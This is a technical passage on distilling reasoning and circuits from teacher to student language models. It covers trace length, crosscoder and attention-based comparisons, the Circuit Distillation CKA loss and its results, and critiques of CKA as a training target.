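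The students' starting points also differed. Three of Griot and colleagues' four students were base models, which had not yet been trained to answer questions, so they had to learn from the traces how to reason through a problem. He and colleagues' students, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, could already do this and only had to learn what to leave out. This difference can't be the full explanation, because gpt-oss-20B could also reason in writing beforehand and still lost accuracy with shortened traces. However, it had to imitate text written by another model, while the Qwen3 models practised on their own.

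*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters often learned better from short, simple reasoning than from long traces, a pattern it calls the small-model learnability gap. Griot and colleagues' student has only 0.8 billion parameters, yet it did better with full traces than with shorter ones from both teachers.

The two findings can both be right, because a short trace isn't necessarily easy for a student to learn from. A solution that is simple from the start may take small steps that a small model can follow, but a summary of a long solution may combine several steps into one that is harder to follow. Griot and colleagues suggest that their more aggressive rewriting model did this. The number of traces may also matter, since a small model that struggles with a few thousand long traces might learn from hundreds of thousands.

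### What teacher and student share inside

A student that writes reasoning similar to its teacher's may not perform similar internal calculations. This matters for interpretability because researchers would like to apply what they find in one model to its students. That is harder with DeepSeek-R1's students, which began as Qwen and Llama models and inherited none of their teacher's weights. A component found in DeepSeek-R1 has no obvious counterpart in them, whereas the attention heads in GPT-2 have counterparts in DistilGPT-2.

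Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for what distillation adds to a student. They used a crosscoder, a network that learns a single list of features from the activations of two models. In its basic form, it turns activations a and b from the two models into one set of feature strengths f, then tries to reconstruct both:

a ≈ D_a f and b ≈ D_b f

Each feature has a column in D_a and another in D_b. If both columns are large, the models share the feature. If one is close to zero, the feature belongs mainly to the other model.

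Baek and Tegmark compared Qwen models with versions of the same models trained on reasoning traces. They found features for activities such as self-reflection and checking calculations, including some specific to the distilled models. They could make a model think at greater length or more directly by strengthening or weakening certain features. This is evidence that distillation changes a student's internal workings as well as its style. But comparing a student with its own starting model can't show that the new features match the teacher's. A student could learn to write "let me check that" using a different internal mechanism, or write it without checking anything.

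A study from April 2026 compared students with their teacher more directly, by testing which earlier sentences each model attends to as it reasons. On MATH problems, the students' agreement with the teacher rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 afterwards. Because most of the agreement existed before distillation, the score of 0.78 alone is not strong evidence that the students copied the teacher's way of reasoning. Different language models train on similar text, and some sentences, such as one that states a plan or an intermediate result, are probably important to any model that continues the solution.

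An interpretability finding about a teacher may hold for its student, but not necessarily because of distillation. The finding might hold equally well for an unrelated model, or fail for a student whose attention patterns look much like the teacher's. DistilGPT-2, for example, kept the broad structure of several of the attention heads its teacher uses to choose names, but still usually chose the wrong name.

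A researcher who wants to rely on such a finding should test it again in the student. For example, if removing a particular sentence from the teacher's reasoning changes its answer, the researcher can remove the matching sentence from the student's reasoning and check whether the student's answer also changes. Running the same test on the student's starting model would show how much of the result came from distillation. Including altered problems like the one about Suzanne's walks would also help.

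## Training a student to copy the teacher's circuit

A developer can train a student to copy its teacher's circuit, instead of checking after training whether the two share one. Somin Wadhwa, Silvio Amir and Byron Wallace propose this in *Circuit Distillation*, released in September 2025 and later revised. Their students learn from the teacher's answers as usual, but an extra loss pulls the activations of certain attention heads towards those of matching heads in the teacher. These students did better on two tasks than students trained by ordinary distillation. But the researchers tested them only on new prompts of the same kinds, so the results don't show whether copying a circuit makes a student more robust.

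### From the teacher's circuit to a loss

In one task, entity tracking, a prompt lists which object is in each of several boxes, and the model must name the object in one of them. Wadhwa and colleagues write the list in the form "The apple is in box F". If it read "Box F contains the apple", a model could find the question's wording earlier in the prompt and copy the word that followed it.

Path patching identifies the circuit using corrupted prompts with random boxes and objects. An attention head is included if replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt makes the right answer much less likely. The search starts with the heads that retrieve the object's name at the end of the prompt, then works back to the heads that supply them with information.

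The next step is to pair heads in the student's circuit with heads in the teacher's. Wadhwa and colleagues disable heads in both models and pair those whose removal has a similar effect on performance. This can pair the wrong heads, because heads with different jobs can be equally important. In the digit task, for example, disabling any one of DistilGPT-2's three main heads reduced its performance more than disabling any one of GPT-2's reduced GPT-2's. Pairing by the size of the drop alone would match all three to the GPT-2 head that moves the numbers, because disabling that head caused GPT-2's largest drop.

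The extra loss uses CKA to compare the paired heads. Let X and Y hold the two heads' activations, with one row for each input and each column shifted so that it averages zero. The linear form of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent calculation makes a table for each head of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. The two heads can therefore have different numbers of activations, as long as they process the same inputs.

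The combined objective is

L = L_answer + λ L_CKA

The first term is the cross-entropy on the teacher's answers. The second term falls as the paired heads' CKA rises, and λ is 0.5. Haskins and Adams' alignment score also combines similarity in activations with similarity in importance, but they used it only to compare finished models.

Training targets only the heads in the student's circuit, which make up 11% to 15% of its attention heads, and leaves the MLPs unchanged. Groups of heads in these models share some weights, so the updates also affect some heads outside the circuit.

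### Results on boxes and beliefs

The entity-tracking teacher is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that this fine-tuning strengthens the circuit Llama models already use to track objects.

The other task, theory of mind, uses short stories about two characters. In one, Carla fills a cup with coffee and Bob fills a bottle with beer. The model must work out what one character believes about an object, often when that character couldn't see what the other did. The teacher for this task is a Llama 3 model of the same size, which Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions.

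The students are Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent. The teachers scored 85% on entity tracking and 76% on theory of mind.

| Training | Weights changed | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68 | 72 | 55 | 58 |
| Teacher's answers | all | 75 | 78 | 60 | 63 |
| Teacher's probabilities | all | 76 | 78 | 61 | 64 |
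| Teacher's answers | circuit heads | 73 | 77 | 59 | 62 |
| CKA on paired heads, no answers | circuit heads | 68 | 73 | 52 | 55 |
| Answers and CKA, random pairs | circuit heads | 58 | 63 | 49 | 49 |
| Answers and CKA, whole layers | circuit heads | 75 | 79 | 61 | 63 |
| Answers and CKA, paired heads | circuit heads | 77 | 82 | 64 | 65 |

The full method scored best in every column. On entity tracking, the larger student gained 10 of the 13 points between its starting score and its teacher's, compared with 6 for ordinary distillation. On theory of mind, it gained 7 of 18 points, compared with 5 or 6.

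Matching the teacher's activations produces part of the gain even without targeting a circuit. On entity tracking, the larger student scored 77% when its circuit heads were trained on answers alone, 79% when whole layers were also matched to the teacher's, and 82% when paired heads were matched instead. The difference between matching whole layers and matching paired heads was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, but not for the larger student on theory of mind (p = 0.19).

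Training with random pairs left every student less accurate than before. This shows that a bad pairing lowers accuracy, but not that the two members of each chosen pair do the same job in their respective models.

Wadhwa and colleagues also trained small models without a teacher, using the same method that had trained the teachers. With 3 billion parameters, these models scored 83% on entity tracking and 66% on theory of mind, one point above the best students. With 1 billion parameters, they scored 77% and 58%, so at that size the teacher helped only on theory of mind. Copying the circuit was better than ordinary distillation but not always better than training a small model directly by the teachers' method.

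The circuits also produced most of the students' performance on their own. With only its circuit active, the larger entity-tracking student scored 79%, three points below its full score. The gap was seven points for the student that learned from answers with all its weights being trained. A smaller gap is useful for interpretability because a researcher who studies only the circuit misses less of the model's behavior. But the smaller gap seems to come from training only the circuit heads rather than from the CKA loss, since it was two points when those heads learned from answers without that loss.

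The larger student's circuit scored 70% before distillation. Training therefore strengthened an existing circuit, which is easier than creating a new one.

### Whether a copied circuit is more robust

Wadhwa and colleagues ran no out-of-distribution or compositional tests. The wording of the box prompts rules out the same shortcut in both training and testing, so the scores don't show whether the students learned others. A compositional test for entity tracking could have objects move between boxes after the list, if the training prompts contained no moves.

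A more direct test would add a cue that the teacher ignores to the student's training data, as Wu and colleagues did with images and bit strings. If copying the circuit protects against shortcuts, the student should keep following the boxes when the cue changes. The closest evidence is from Chormai and colleagues, whose image students resisted a planted cue much better, though not fully, when they matched only the teacher's task-relevant activations.

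Copying a circuit can't make a student more reliable than the circuit. For example, a student that perfectly copied GPT-2's circuit for handling years would also copy its mistake on prompts that give the end year first.

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined circuit in the teacher, which is still difficult to find. They describe the pairing of components as heuristic and think better matching could improve the results. They tested only two tasks, on fairly small models. Each circuit serves one task, so the method suits a developer who wants to transfer a particular ability rather than build a general replacement for the teacher.

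### The rotation objection

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, argues that raw activations are the wrong thing to copy. Suppose a layer produces activations h and the next layer reads them through weights W. Rotating the activations by a matrix Q changes every number in h, but if the reading weights rotate the opposite way, the result is the same:

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

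The two networks compute the same function using different coordinates, so a loss that compares their activations number by number would penalise the difference.

Han measured this on layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. As the rotation increased, the squared difference between the original and rotated activations grew from 0 to about 700,000 per input, while CKA stayed at exactly 1. In a real transformer, the layers' normalisation steps allow only some rotations to cancel perfectly. But there is no normalisation step between an attention head's output and the weights that multiply it, so the argument holds exactly for the activations that Wadhwa and colleagues match.

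To illustrate the two measures, suppose a teacher's head represents four prompts as (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first number separates the first two prompts, and the second separates the last two. The table compares three possible student heads.

| Student's head | Total squared difference | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Same activations | 0 | 1 |
| Activations rotated by 90° | 40 | 1 |
| Second number always 0 | 2 | 0.994 |

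The rotated head keeps all the information, yet its squared difference is 20 times that of the head that can't separate the last two prompts. Rotation correctly doesn't change CKA, but losing the distinction between those two prompts barely lowers it, because that distinction is small compared with the other one. If the answer depended on the lost distinction, the student would fail despite a CKA of 0.994.

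### A broken model with a CKA of 0.99

Han also argues that matching CKA is not enough, even though CKA ignores rotations. The main experiment starts with a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B in which 40% of the middle layers have new random weights. Training then raises the CKA between the copy and the original, layer by layer, without using the original's outputs.

The average CKA rose from about 0.90 to 0.998 on the kind of text used in training, but the model still didn't work. Its perplexity was 742 times the original's, and its most likely next token matched the original's only 2% of the time. Adding a loss on the original's output probabilities brought perplexity to within 1% of the original's and the match rate to 98%.

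A harder version gave every layer random weights and compared the losses separately.

| Loss | CKA | Perplexity relative to the original | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 times | about 0% |
| Outputs only | 0.894 | 1.02 times | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 times | 92% |

The model that learned from outputs alone worked almost perfectly and had a CKA of 0.894. The damaged copy in the first experiment had a similar CKA before any repair. A CKA near 0.9 is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model works.

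The comparison isn't entirely fair because Han applied the CKA loss only at the last token of each passage, while the output loss covered every token. When Han restricted the output loss to the last token as well, perplexity stayed more than 700 times too high, so some of the CKA loss's failure may come from covering so little of each passage. A small network without this complication gave a milder version of the same result. Training its hidden layer to match a teacher's with a loss unaffected by rotation produced a CKA of 0.79 but only 50% agreement on a two-class task, which is no better than guessing. Training it to match the teacher's outputs gave nearly 100% agreement.

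CKA ignores rotations, which protects it from the first objection but also means it can fail. It doesn't measure whether the student's activations are in the coordinates that the student's next layer needs. A layer can hold all the right information in a form that the rest of the network can't use.

Han's first objection therefore doesn't apply to *Circuit Distillation*, but the second applies to its CKA term when used alone. Consistent with this, matching paired heads without training on the answers raised the larger student's entity-tracking score by only one point and lowered both students' theory-of-mind scores by three. In the full method, the loss on answers also trains the weights applied to each head's output, so it can favour coordinates that lead to right answers.

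Adding CKA to an output loss raised accuracy by three to five points for Wadhwa and colleagues' students, but slightly worsened Han's results. Han's output loss had already restored the model almost completely, leaving little for CKA to improve. Han also matched whole layers instead of selected heads.

CKA has other weaknesses as a training target. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard version approaches 1 even for unrelated data when there are few inputs and many activations, which could be a problem in small training batches. A corrected version reduces this bias. The score can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower it for otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance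 Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can push it towards 0.

### Matching what activations do

Another approach compares the effects of activations instead of their geometry. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) applies activation patching to both teacher and student during training, and trains the student to match the teacher's output after each swap. In the box task, this could mean copying the activations for box F from a prompt where the box holds an apple into one where it holds a key. If the teacher's answer changes to "apple", the student's should too. The student's later layers must then use the information in the same way as the teacher's, even if the two models represent it in different coordinates. The method still needs a map between the two models' components.

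*OPMD* (2026) passes the teacher's activations through small learned converters into a frozen copy of the student, which avoids comparing coordinates. The converters are trained on this combined model's outputs, so they must put the teacher's information into a form the student's layers can already use. The student then learns from the combined model on text the student writes, and after training it runs without the teacher or the converters.

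All these losses act only on the inputs used in training. Han randomly reinitialized 40% of the middle layers in Llama-3.1-8B and trained the model on the original's outputs. Its perplexity matched the original's on text from the training domain but was 159 times as high on text from another domain. Adding text from that second domain to the training data reduced the ratio to 1.10. The gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary pretrained student, which would start with some ability in both domains, but the losses still wouldn't train it to match its teacher on inputs left out of training.
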